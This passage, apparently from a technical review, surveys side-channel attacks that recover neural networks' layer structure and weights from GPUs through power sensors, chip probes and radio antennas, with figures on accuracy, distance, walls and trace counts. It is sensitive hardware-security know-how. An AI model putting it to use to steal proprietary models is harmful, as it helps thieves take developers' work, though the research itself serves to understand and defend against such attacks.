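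Most of the networks were easy to tell apart by eye. Traces from the same family had similar shapes but different lengths, so the three DenseNets could be told apart by running time. Networks from different families sometimes ran for about the same time, but the shapes of their traces differed. For example, NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, but its signal repeatedly dropped almost to zero.

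Published speeds are an unreliable guide, however. MobileNetV2 took longer than the original MobileNet, although its designers had found it faster on a phone. The attacker therefore has to record the candidates on the same kind of board as the target, running the same software.

To automate the comparison, Horváth and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify the traces. They made eight copies of each network with different random weights, and used five to train the classifier and three to test it. The classifier identified 99% of the 900 test traces correctly, using only one trace per decision. Because the test copies had weights that were not used in training, the result also confirms that weights have little effect on a trace's overall shape.

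The attacker in this experiment has to know that the victim is running one of the 15 networks. The researchers also recorded the training and test traces on the same board, so the 99% result doesn't show how well the attack works on another board. They slowed the GPU's cores to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of the top speed that Chmielewski and Weissbart give. Slowing the cores stretches the trace, but an attacker may not be able to do this on a locked product.

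Horváth and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could recover an unlisted network layer by layer, much as Kurian and colleagues later did on the Edge TPU. In Horváth and colleagues' demonstration, removing a single ReLU from a network with three layers of 32 neurons visibly changed the trace.

### Comparing the cable with the chip

A sensor on the power cable measures the current drawn by the whole card. At 47,000 samples a second, it can't follow changes faster than about 23 kHz. A probe over the chip picks up signals from a much smaller area but can follow individual clock cycles. The table shows what the experiments found with each.

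| | Sensor on the power cable | Probe over a Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number and order of layers | All steps correct for 40 of 64 networks | Four, five and six fully connected layers easy to count |
| Activation functions | Often confused | Four functions distinguished by running time |
| Neurons in a fully connected layer | No separate result | Approximate number |
| Kernel size, stride and padding | About 97% correct for each | Only by recognising a known network |
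| Images per inference | About 64 to 96 for ImageNet networks | 1 |

The sampling rates explain the results for activation functions. The cable sensor takes a sample every 21 microseconds, so it would get only one or two samples of the 33-microsecond ReLU on the Jetson Nano and could not measure the 10-microsecond difference between ReLU and sigmoid. Large batches help because they make every step last longer.

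The comparison is less fair for convolutions, where the cable sensor's apparent advantage comes from the analysis. Maia and colleagues trained a series of neural networks on tens of thousands of steps, while Chmielewski and Weissbart read their traces by eye. None of these studies applied the cable method to recordings from a chip probe, but there is no obvious reason it would not work, since those recordings contain the same layer timings in finer detail.

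A probe that covers only a small part of the chip can still reveal a network's structure, because all the cores work on the same step at the same time. Horváth and colleagues scanned the Jetson Nano's chip and found several positions from which the attack would work. They also averaged every 1,000 samples into one, which left a resolution of one microsecond, or 76 clock cycles. A high sampling rate and a precise probe position matter more for extracting weights. For that purpose, Horváth and colleagues took 20 billion samples a second, or about 22 per clock cycle, on a newer Jetson board in *Kraken*.

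### Measurements on newer hardware

These attacks on structure date from 2021 to 2024, and the cable experiments used desktop cards that are now old. More recently, researchers have measured the supply current of the H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, to help inspectors check compliance with agreements on AI. Their method identifies the kind of workload a GPU is running rather than the layers of a network.

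Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply wires of one H200. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Using five seconds of signal, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

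Gargiulo and Kulp found that almost all of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and the accuracy was still 94.6% when they reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 samples a second. The three-dollar sensor is faster than that, so its low speed is probably not a great handicap on the power cable of a modern GPU. They did not examine whether the signal contains enough detail to separate the layers of a language model.

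*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 GPU and trained a detector only on work that the operator had declared. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among normal inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. All the AI work used one small transformer, so the experiment could not test whether the supply current reveals differences in network structure.

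The clearest measurement of a language model's layers comes from a CPU. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, the researchers held a probe under the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a model with about a billion parameters. As the model generated one token (a word or part of a word), its 16 transformer blocks appeared one after another in the trace. The researchers already knew the model and wanted to read its output, so they did not try to recover hyperparameters.

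Transformers on GPUs can also leak their structure without an attached sensor. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred details of transformers' layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) from the GPU's power and temperature readings, using only ordinary user privileges.

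## Can a GPU be read from across a room or through a wall?

An attacker with an antenna can recover much of a network's structure from a few metres away, and an ordinary wall makes little difference at short range. Two research groups have shown this on graphics cards in desktop computers. The attack works best when the attacker has practised on the same model of card with the same software, and the most-quoted accuracy figures come from tests under those conditions.

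### Reading layers from 2 metres

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that the electromagnetic emission from a graphics card's memory clock appears and disappears as the card switches between performance levels to save power. With an antenna 6 metres away, they used this pattern to identify which of 50 popular websites a computer was opening, with up to 93.2% accuracy. When they held an NVIDIA card at one level, the switching stopped, but the strength of the emission varied with the card's memory traffic.

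A card stays at one level while it runs a neural network, so an attack on networks has to use this second effect. Liang and colleagues did so in *CLAIRVOYANCE*. They tuned a software-defined radio to the 1.7 GHz memory signal of an RTX 2080 and placed the antenna 2 metres from the computer, first in the open and then behind a drywall partition 16 cm thick. They say the attack works from several metres, but they tested it only at 2 metres.

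The researchers read the traces of VGG16 and ResNet18 by eye. A convolution began with a burst of spikes, continued in an arc and ended with a gap. A fully connected layer looked even throughout. Pooling and ReLU were usually too short to see, but VGG16's third convolution took about half as long as its second, which suggested that pooling between them had shrunk the data. The partition weakened the signal, but the researchers could still recognise the main layers after reversing the clock's deliberate frequency variation.

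To estimate kernel sizes, strides and numbers of kernels, Liang and colleagues measured how long a convolution takes with different settings. An attacker can't simply calculate these times, because a layer with less work to do can take longer. With 64 kernels of 3 × 3 and a 96 × 96 input, the layer lasted about 12,300 samples with stride 2 and only 5,400 with stride 1, although stride 2 produces about a quarter as many outputs. With 5 × 5 kernels and stride 1, a layer of 128 kernels was faster than one of 32. The likely reason is that GPU software has several methods for computing a convolution and chooses between them depending on the settings. The attacker therefore has to time every candidate on a similar card.

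Some candidate layer settings also take nearly the same time to run. A layer with 64 kernels of 3 × 3 and stride 1 was hard to distinguish from one with 256 kernels of 5 × 5 and stride 4. Liang and colleagues suggest recording many inferences and choosing the setting that best fits all of them.

The researchers call the work preliminary and give no accuracy figures. They also knew which networks they were looking at, and a layer is much easier to find in a noisy trace if you know it should be there. The experiment is good evidence that the signal carries information about the network's layers across a distance of 2 metres and through a light wall, but weaker evidence that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown network.

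### Training a program to read the signal

Xiao and colleagues addressed that weakness in 2026 with an attack called ModelSpy, which uses a trained neural network instead of inspection by eye. They used the same model of radio as Liang and colleagues but tuned it to 5 GHz, just below a Wi-Fi band. The radio and antenna fit in a backpack. They kept the antenna 1 metre from the computer except when testing the effect of distance.

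The main obstacle was training data. With only five types of layer, a network of 100 layers has about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences, so the program has to learn what individual layers look like from a large and varied set of examples. Each example needs labels that show when every layer starts and ends. Adding these labels to a radio recording is laborious because the radio and the GPU run on separate clocks.

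Xiao and colleagues got around this by using memory records from their own GPU. NVIDIA's profiling software can log a card's memory reads and writes together with the layer that is running at each moment, so the labels come automatically. The log can stand in for the radio signal because the two rise and fall together. The training had two steps:

1. The program learned from the memory logs of 2,300 networks. The researchers added random noise to the logs, which are smoother than radio recordings.
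2. It then adapted to real signals by training briefly on radio recordings of 260 other networks.

The attacker needs the profiling software only on their own computer. Pre-training on memory logs raised the share of correctly labelled moments from 92.5% to 97.6%, and hyperparameter accuracy from 86.2% to about 94%.

To read a victim's trace, the program first replaces brief spikes with typical nearby values and averages the signal to one value every 0.1 milliseconds. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then compares all parts of the trace with one another, which can help it recognise a layer in a noisy stretch from what comes before and after. The program labels each moment with a layer type, such as convolution or pooling. Eleven small estimators then predict hyperparameters, such as kernel size or the number of attention heads. Each makes a prediction for every moment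 of a layer, and the most frequent value is the final answer.

Xiao and colleagues compared their program, ModelSpy, with the one Maia and colleagues had built for the power cable, after retraining the older program on the same radio recordings. The older program labelled 87.1% of moments correctly, 10.5 percentage points less than ModelSpy. But ModelSpy was also trained on memory logs, and without them it scored 92.5%. About half of its advantage therefore comes from the extra training data and half from the design of the program.

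### What the accuracy figures measure

The main test used 260 networks the program had not seen in training, with ten inferences of each on five NVIDIA cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. NVIDIA sold considerably faster cards in both generations, though Xiao and colleagues call these five high-end. Some networks were variants of published designs such as AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, an early transformer for text. The rest were random combinations of layers. The deepest had 152 layers, but the average was about 15, judging by the researchers' totals.

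The test networks were new, but they were built the same way as the training networks, with the same layer types, image sizes and batch sizes. The experiment shows that the program can handle new combinations of parts it was trained on. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty with other parts, such as even-sized kernels.

On average, the program labelled 97.6% of moments correctly. The share of layers it identified may differ, because a long layer contains many more moments than a short one. Suppose a convolution lasts 9.8 milliseconds and the ReLU after it lasts 0.2. At one label every 0.1 milliseconds, the convolution gets 98 labels and the ReLU gets 2. A program that labelled every moment a convolution would score 98% but miss one of the two layers. The program had the most trouble with fully connected layers, batch normalisation, average pooling and additions. Xiao and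 colleagues attribute this partly to short running times and partly to a shortage of training examples.

A second measure is the edit distance (the same count of corrections that Maia and colleagues used) divided by the true number of layers. It treats all layers equally. The table gives the averages for variants of well-known designs.

| Design | Corrections per 100 layers |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6 |
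| VGG | 7.9 |
| BERT | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 |
| ResNet-101 | 20 |

For ResNet-101, the attacker would have to make about one correction for every five layers. The "101" counts only layers with weights, but the edit distance also counts operations such as batch normalisation and ReLU as layers. A standard ResNet-101 has about 340 layers by that count, so the recovered list would contain nearly 70 errors. The overall average was 14 corrections per 100 layers. Maia and colleagues reported 11.8 at the power cable, with different cards and networks.

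ModelSpy's 94.0% accuracy for hyperparameters fell to 84.2% for fully connected layers and 78.3% for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Xiao and colleagues define accuracy as the share of *estimated* hyperparameters that are correct, so a layer that ModelSpy misses entirely may not lower it. ModelSpy also lacks a step like the integer program that made neighbouring layers agree in the power-cable attack, and adding one would probably improve its results.

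As with measurements at the power cable, the recovered list doesn't show where a ResNet's shortcuts begin, so Xiao and colleagues' phrase "complete architecture" is too strong for networks with branches.

They also trained reconstructed versions of VGG, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to classify small colour photos. The copies' accuracy was within about 1 percentage point of the originals'. As with the measurements at the power cable, similar accuracy doesn't show that the copies are exact. The recovered list of layers was least accurate for ResNet-101 of all the designs, for example, but its copy still performed almost as well as the original.

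### How far the signal carries

The abstract by Xiao, Feng and colleagues reports accuracies of 97.6% and 94.0% alongside "a working distance of up to 6 m", but those accuracies come from the experiments at 1 metre. Their conference slides give an accuracy of 81.7% for hyperparameters at 5 metres.

The distance tests used one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 of the unseen networks. The program labelled at least 86.7% of moments correctly at 5 metres, but only 42.3% at 7 metres. That is far below the 75% that labelling everything "convolution" would have scored in the power-cable study. That study used a different mix of networks, but a score this low probably means little useful information is left at 7 metres. The researchers consider the attack effective up to 6 metres.

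Accuracy drops steeply between 5 and 7 metres, even though the antenna still receives about half as much power at 7 metres as at 5. An antenna that collects twice as much power from the GPU's direction should therefore restore most of the lost accuracy, as long as it doesn't also collect more noise. Xiao and colleagues report that a preliminary test with a parabolic dish worked from more than 10 metres, but give no accuracy figure. The 6-metre limit depends on their antenna, so an attacker with a larger one could probably work from farther away.

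*Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a directional antenna 14 metres away received data from a GPU at 133 bits per second, with fewer than 0.7% of the bits wrong. But a program on the victim's computer was deliberately transmitting the data by making the GPU alternate between computation and memory access in a chosen rhythm. Each bit lasted about 7.5 milliseconds, far longer than many layers take to run. The experiment therefore shows that the emission reaches 14 metres, but it doesn't show that an attacker could read a network's structure from that distance.

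### Wood, glass and concrete

Xiao and colleagues also placed different walls between the antenna and the RTX 3060 Ti.

| Barrier | Moments labelled correctly | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |

These values come from their chart. In the text, they write that the accuracy for layer types "remains above 90.1%" behind every wall. That is true, but the lowest value in the chart is 96.0%, so the 90.1% may be left over from an earlier draft. The text and chart agree on the hyperparameters, where concrete had the largest effect.

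Xiao and colleagues tested the same set-up twice without a wall, training and testing on an RTX 3060 Ti each time. The accuracy for hyperparameters was 88.4% in the wall experiment and 92.8% in the comparison of different cards. This 4.4-point gap is larger than the effect of any wall in the table, so the differences between wood, glass and concrete mean little.

A single concrete wall is not much of an obstacle to an attacker standing right behind it. Zhan and colleagues had earlier compared the signals from six cards at 1 metre with and without a wall. A plaster wall removed between 5% and 26% of the power, and a concrete wall about 15 cm thick removed between 63% and 86%. Moving the antenna from 1 metre to between 1.6 and 2.7 metres in open air would cause the same loss as the concrete, and ModelSpy works well at those distances.

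The same calculation suggests that concrete would reduce a range of 6 metres to between 2.2 and 3.7 metres. The true reduction is probably greater, because Zhan and colleagues measured signals at 810 MHz and 2 GHz, and concrete usually absorbs more at ModelSpy's 5 GHz. Xiao and colleagues tested distance and walls separately, so they give no result for an antenna several metres away on the other side of a wall, although they describe the attack as working "from several meters away, even through walls".

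The computer's own case can also block some of the signal. Zhan and colleagues found that the memory signal carried more than 3 metres in almost every direction when the case had a translucent side panel, which is common on gaming computers. An all-metal case weakened the signal in some directions, but in many others they could still detect it at 3 metres or more.

Nearby transmitters can interfere with the attack more than a wall does. When Xiao and colleagues put a busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer, the share of correctly labelled moments fell to 88.4%. With the access point 2 metres away, it was back to 96.6%.

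### Unfamiliar cards and software

The attack loses much more accuracy when the victim's card differs from the one the attacker used for training. Xiao and colleagues trained the program on each of the five cards in turn and tested it on all five. The table shows their average results.

| Training and test cards | Moments labelled correctly | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.6% | 94.0% |
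| Two different 30-series models | 91.6% | 84.1% |
| Two different 40-series models | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| One 30-series and one 40-series model | 70.5% | 67.7% |

In their text, Xiao and colleagues swap the 91.6% and the 85.5%, but their full grid of results shows which is which.

The headline figures are in the top row, so they assume that the attacker has trained on the same model of card as the victim's. Xiao and colleagues do not describe a test on a second card of the same model, which would show how much the results depend on the individual card. Maia and colleagues ran such a test at the power cable and lost little accuracy, but their sensor recorded a different signal.

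An attacker who doesn't know the victim's card may be able to identify it from its radio emissions. Zhan and colleagues note that many card models have their own set of memory clock frequencies, one for each performance level. An attacker can narrow down the model by checking which of these frequencies appear, then buy one to practise on. Training the attack on several card models at once might also help, as it did in the power-cable attack.

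Software matters about as much as hardware, because PyTorch and TensorFlow often compute the same layer in different ways. A program trained only on PyTorch labelled just 66.9% of moments correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, and one trained only on TensorFlow labelled 82.8% correctly when the victim used PyTorch. Training on both brought accuracy back to at least 95% for either one. This takes the attacker little extra work, since the memory logs need no manual labelling.

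Some tools merge neighbouring layers, such as a convolution and the ReLU after it. Xiao and colleagues propose adding labels for the merged layers. They report little loss of accuracy, apart from occasional mistakes with batch normalisation.

### The need for large batches

Each inference in the ModelSpy experiments processed a batch of inputs, with the batch size chosen at random from 64, 128, 256, 512 and 784. Large batches lengthen the signal, as they do at the power cable, but the recordings still lasted only 0.12 seconds on average. With an average batch of about 350 inputs, that is a third of a millisecond per input, or three to four values for the entire network at ModelSpy's resolution. A real inference on a single image takes longer than a third of a millisecond because starting each layer takes some time regardless of its size. Even so, many layers would be too short to appear separately.

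This limits which systems the results apply to. A server that sorts a large photo archive may well process images in batches of hundreds. A car's camera system has to react to each frame as it arrives, so it usually processes one or a few images at a time. Xiao and colleagues give self-driving cars as a main example of a target, but their experiments do not cover batches this small.

They assume that the attacker doesn't know the batch size or the image size. This is an improvement on the power-cable attack, which required knowing both to infer hyperparameters. However, the program's training data included all five batch sizes and all five image sizes, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with other sizes, such as a batch of 100.

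Small batches may not rule out long-range attacks. Liang and colleagues found that a single image of 96 × 96 pixels gave a usable signal on the RTX 2080, but three images of 28 × 28 did not. Their recordings had finer time resolution than ModelSpy's, which makes short layers easier to see but also lets in more noise.

### Two claims to be first

Liang and colleagues call *CLAIRVOYANCE* the first attack to steal a network from a GPU at a distance using its emissions. Four years later, Xiao and colleagues called ModelSpy the first long-range attack that can reconstruct the complete architecture of an unseen network. The two claims are compatible because Liang and colleagues showed that layers are visible in emissions recorded at a distance, and Xiao and colleagues were the first to test this automatically on hundreds of new networks and measure the errors.

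Xiao and colleagues are less fair when they list *CLAIRVOYANCE* among methods that only recognise previously seen architectures. Liang and colleagues identified individual layers and estimated their settings, which in principle also works for a new design, though they didn't test it on one. Xiao and colleagues compared ModelSpy with the power-cable method rather than with *CLAIRVOYANCE*, so there is no direct comparison of the two long-range attacks.

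ModelSpy won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a leading security conference, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*. Xiao and colleagues have published their code and recordings, so anyone with an ordinary NVIDIA card can rerun the main analyses in about an hour and a half. Rerunning them checks the calculations but doesn't test whether the attack works with a different antenna, building or card. No independent group appears to have published a full replication of either attack.

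Other work offers partial support, however. Working separately, with different cards and at different frequencies, the two groups both found that memory traffic shapes a signal that an antenna can pick up from across a room. A third group, Horvath and colleagues, recorded emissions from an RTX 4090 through glass at 1 metre, but they were trying to recover a language model's weights rather than its structure.

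The newest cards in the ModelSpy experiments went on sale in 2023. No one seems to have published an attempt to recover a network's structure from a distance on any later generation. ModelSpy lost so much accuracy between the 30 and 40 series that an attacker would have to retrain it for newer cards, and the results could be better or worse.

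## Can the weights be recovered as well as the structure?

Researchers have extracted weights from the first one or two layers of networks on edge GPUs, but no one has copied every weight of a trained network from a GPU. Weights are harder to get than structure because each one affects only a few of the many bits that a GPU switches in the same clock cycle. Simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that even a perfect recording would not always reveal the weights, because different weights can produce exactly the same signal. An approximate copy of the network is much easier to make and is often all that a thief needs.

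### How partial sums expose single weights

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) were the first to extract weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked networks running with TensorRT on the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

A GPU instruction can only take a few numbers at a time, so the chip builds up the result of a convolution in steps. At each step, it overwrites a register with a new partial sum:

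new sum = old sum + w · x

An attacker who knows the old sum and the input x can guess the weight w, calculate the new sum and predict how many bits of the register will flip. The attacker then uses correlation analysis to find the guess that best fits the traces, and moves on to the next weight. The attack would be infeasible without partial sums, because the final result depends on all the kernel's weights at once.

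The number of weights an attacker must guess at once depends on the number format. With 16-bit floating-point weights, each partial sum involves one new weight. Horvath and colleagues assumed that weights lie between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 candidates. With 8-bit integers, one instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all four products to the sum, so the attacker would have to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so that only one weight affects the sum and there are only 256 candidates.

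TensorRT's code isn't public, so the researchers disassembled the compiled program to find the order in which it adds the products. They then had to find where in the trace the chip handles each weight. On a practice device, they recorded one set of inferences with a weight held constant and another with that weight changed at random. Where the two sets differed by more than chance would explain, the chip was probably processing that weight.

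A GPU's scheduling varies slightly from run to run, so the same step can appear at slightly different points in different traces. Horvath and colleagues therefore had to align the traces around each step before comparing them.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

The main target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 128 | 1,024 |
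| Clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |

The number of traces needed varied widely between weights. On the Orin Nano, the average was about 300,000. When the board processed 16 images at once instead of one, the attack needed about 500,000 traces. The increase is small because a GPU of this size can't run all the extra work simultaneously, so it mostly takes longer. Horvath and colleagues also recovered biases on the Jetson Nano and weights from a fully connected layer on the Orin Nano.

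The text of the paper describes extracting one kernel from the first two layers, so it is unclear how the researchers arrived at the 9,564 parameters in their summary. The network's weights were also random rather than trained. Once the traces are aligned, recovering each 16-bit weight takes about six minutes of computing, so a million weights would take more than 11 years unless the attacker spread the work over many machines. Horvath and colleagues say that copying a whole network was beyond their means but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

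They also expected deeper layers to need the same number of traces, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs, but the later simulations contradict that expectation.

### Adding up the signals of many threads

In *Kraken*, published in March 2026, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Orin Nano again, now at 920 MHz and with the network running on the GPU's Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Most large networks use Tensor Cores because they are much faster than the general-purpose cores targeted in *BarraCUDA*. Tensor Cores also do more calculations at once, which makes the signal of any single calculation harder to isolate.

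A GPU runs its threads, or parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp execute the same instruction at about the same time, and many of their calculations use the same weight with different inputs. *BarraCUDA* predicted the signal of one thread and treated the others as noise. In *Kraken*, the researchers predicted the combined signal of all the calculations that share a weight:

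P = Σ HD(old sum, new sum)

HD is the Hamming distance, and Σ adds up the flipped bits over all these calculations. For example, suppose the guessed weight is 3 and the GPU multiplies it by 1 and by 2. One sum goes from 0 to 3, which flips two bits. The other goes from 4 (0100) to 10 (1010), which flips three, so the prediction for this guess is 5.

The paper describes the prediction as covering all 32 threads of a warp. In the experiment it covered only 16 sums, because each instruction multiplies a weight by 16 different inputs. The warp's other simultaneous sums involve other weights and still act as noise.

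The researchers also used the fact that a convolution applies the same weight repeatedly as the kernel moves across the image. They took two or three moments at which the chip uses the same weight, added the predicted signals, and compared the total with the square of the summed measurements. Squaring worked best in their experiments. With three moments combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

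Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The layer had 32 kernels of 3 × 3. They again set three of every four input numbers to zero, so that only one weight acted at a time. Without this, they expect the attack to need more traces and a search through four weights together.

*Kraken* gives two averages for the number of traces needed per weight, 300,000 and 100,000, in the same paragraph without explaining the difference. It contrasts the lower figure with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* needed, but *BarraCUDA* reported an average of about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, with a maximum of 3 million. Depending on which average is correct, *Kraken*'s method needed either about as many traces as *BarraCUDA*'s or a third as many, though against a faster and noisier target.

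Storing weights as small integers can reveal a little about them. Software usually scales the weights so that the largest one takes the largest available integer. It often does this separately for each block of weights, so an attacker who knows the block size knows that every block contains one such value, but not which weight has it.

### A language model from 1 metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tried to extract weights from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 and placed the antenna 1 metre from the chip, behind glass.

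Before trying to recover a weight, the researchers tested whether any information about the weights reaches an antenna 25 cm away with no glass in between. They recorded 300,000 traces while the card processed 128 copies of the same input, holding one weight constant in some traces and changing it at random in others. The two sets of traces differed measurably, so even a single weight affects the signal. Repeating an input 128 times probably makes the effect easier to detect, and an ordinary user's requests wouldn't contain this repetition.

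On this card, the result of one Tensor Core instruction depends on eight weights. For the recovery test at 1 metre, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them and tried to find the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input.

The paper gives results for three weights, one from each of three matrices in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first among the candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The correct value for a given weight would rank in the top twelve by chance only about once in 425 attempts, so the signal very probably carries information about the weights. But the attack identified only one of the three. The paper presents these weights as examples, so the results don't show how often the attack would succeed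 on others.

An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights would face a much larger search. The researchers calculate that finding one weight could take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses. The method also requires varying one input while holding the other seven constant. Users of a language model can't do that, because they choose only words, and the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

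The attack would be more useful against a customised model. Developers often adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A thief could download the public model and would then need to extract only the added weights. Horvath and colleagues give this as their main scenario, but they tested the attack on ordinary weights of the public model. They say exploiting the long-range leak is not yet practical.

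The length of a reply is much easier to read from the trace. The model runs once for every token it generates, and each run appears as a separate block. With replies of one to five tokens, the researchers could count the blocks. The first block was always longer than the others. Processing more requests at once also lengthened the blocks, though not in proportion to the number of requests.

### Why a perfect recording isn't enough

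All of these experiments stopped at the first or second layer, so in November 2026 Qaiss and colleagues asked what would happen if an attacker continued to later layers. Three of the colleagues, Horvath, Batina and Yarom, had also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*.

One test of weight recovery used simulated leakage instead of antenna measurements. For each partial sum in a network, a program calculated the number of bits set or flipped and gave the attacker that exact, noise-free value. The attacker recovered the weights one by one, using each result to calculate the next partial sum, so any error carried over to later weights. Under the same conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover an AES key.

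The main target was a trained eight-layer classifier of small colour photos, with about 550,000 weights in 16-bit floating point. The first layer was easy to recover exactly, but several deeper layers still had errors even with 150,000 perfect traces.

A slightly wrong guess is harder to reject for a weight than for a cipher key. A good cipher scrambles its data so thoroughly that if a key guess is wrong by one bit, the predicted values look nothing like the true ones. But multiplying by a weight of 0.3001 gives nearly the same products as multiplying by 0.3, and rounding often removes even that small difference.

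A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only 11 significant binary digits, or about three decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers are 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16, but only 0.00024 apart between 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the true weight is about 0.3, the input is 0.5 and the sum so far is around 10. The next larger weight is 0.00024 higher, so its product with the input is 0.00012 higher. The chip rounds the new sum to a multiple of 0.0078, so both weights give the same result in about 63 of 64 cases.

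Qaiss and colleagues measured how often rounding makes the true weight indistinguishable from a neighbouring value, which they call a collision. Rounding in the multiplication alone caused collisions for about 25% of inputs. The figure was about 50% for the second weight in a kernel, whose product the chip adds to an existing sum. It approached 100% for the last weights in long kernels, because the sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products. Even when two sums differ, they can have the same number of bits set or flipped.

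A collision in one trace doesn't matter if another trace separates the two candidates. With perfect recordings, one such trace is enough to tell them apart, so collecting more traces reduces errors. But if two candidates collide for every input the attacker uses, the recordings can't distinguish them.

The severity of this problem depends on the number format. Integer arithmetic doesn't round this way, and Qaiss and colleagues say integer networks may be easier to copy, though they did not test any. The Llama model in *Kraken* multiplied 16-bit numbers but kept its sums in 32 bits, which should also make collisions much rarer. The simulation is therefore most relevant to networks that keep their sums in 16 bits, as TensorRT did on the Jetson Nano.

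### Less variety in deeper layers

Correlation analysis needs inputs that vary. If a weight always multiplies the same number, its contribution to the signal is always the same and the attacker learns almost nothing from it. The attacker can choose varied inputs for the first layer, but deeper layers receive only what earlier layers pass on.

Networks tend to reduce this variety. A classifier turns thousands of different cat photos into the single answer "cat", discarding differences between them along the way. ReLU also replaces negative numbers with zero, so some weights in deep layers multiply zero for nearly every photo.

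Earlier experiments missed this effect because they covered only shallow layers, and some also used random weights. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their network random weights between −5 and 5, as in *BarraCUDA*, the numbers became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer onward. With PyTorch's default random weights, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attacker got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onward. The numbers in the trained network stayed more varied, so the attacker could recover weights from much deeper layers.

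Realistic photos also produced fewer errors than random pixels in nearly every layer. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing what kind of data the victim's network normally processes.

Another improvement uses the fact that each kernel is applied at many positions in an image. A weight may multiply zero almost every time at the edge, but a wide range of values near the centre. Qaiss and colleagues had the program choose, for each weight, the position with the most distinct inputs. *Kraken* combines several positions instead. The simulation didn't test combining positions, so its trace counts aren't a strict minimum.

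### Approximate copies

An attacker seldom needs the exact weights. With 5,000 perfect traces, Qaiss and colleagues built a copy of the eight-layer network that classified photos about as accurately as the original, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. They then attacked two larger networks.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Perfect traces for an equally accurate copy |
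|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

The figure for the small network holds if the signal follows the number of flipped bits. If the signal follows the number of bits set to 1, the attacker needs about 20,000 traces.

Approximate copies work because most small errors disappear. The rounding that hides a weight's last digit from the attacker also keeps that digit from having much effect on the network. In one test, researchers changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount, and after a few more additions, more than 80% of the partial sums matched the originals. ReLU also removes errors when it turns both the correct number and the wrong one into zero.

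Errors in a weight's sign are more serious. As in the microcontroller experiments, signs are hard to recover when a layer's inputs are never negative. The copy of the small network was less accurate with 6,000 and 7,000 traces than with 5,000 because the attack had reversed the signs for one of the classes. With a few labelled photos, the attacker can notice that the copy always gets this class wrong and reverse the signs again. For VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the researchers corrected the signs by checking which choice gave better correlations in the next layer.

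The number of layers appears to affect the difficulty of the attack more than the number of weights. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and the attack on it failed in the second-to-last layer even with 200,000 traces. That attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. Within VGG-11, the attack needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

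Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. Their figures fit this conclusion, but they come from three networks, one of which the attack could not fully copy. Still, the figures are strong evidence against the earlier expectation that deeper layers would need no more traces than shallow ones. They also cast doubt on the conclusion in *CSI NN* that the effort grows only in proportion to a network's size.

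The simulation also makes the attacker's task easier by leaving out the recovery of the batch normalisation settings. Each channel has four of these, and a real attacker would need them too.

### Adding realistic noise

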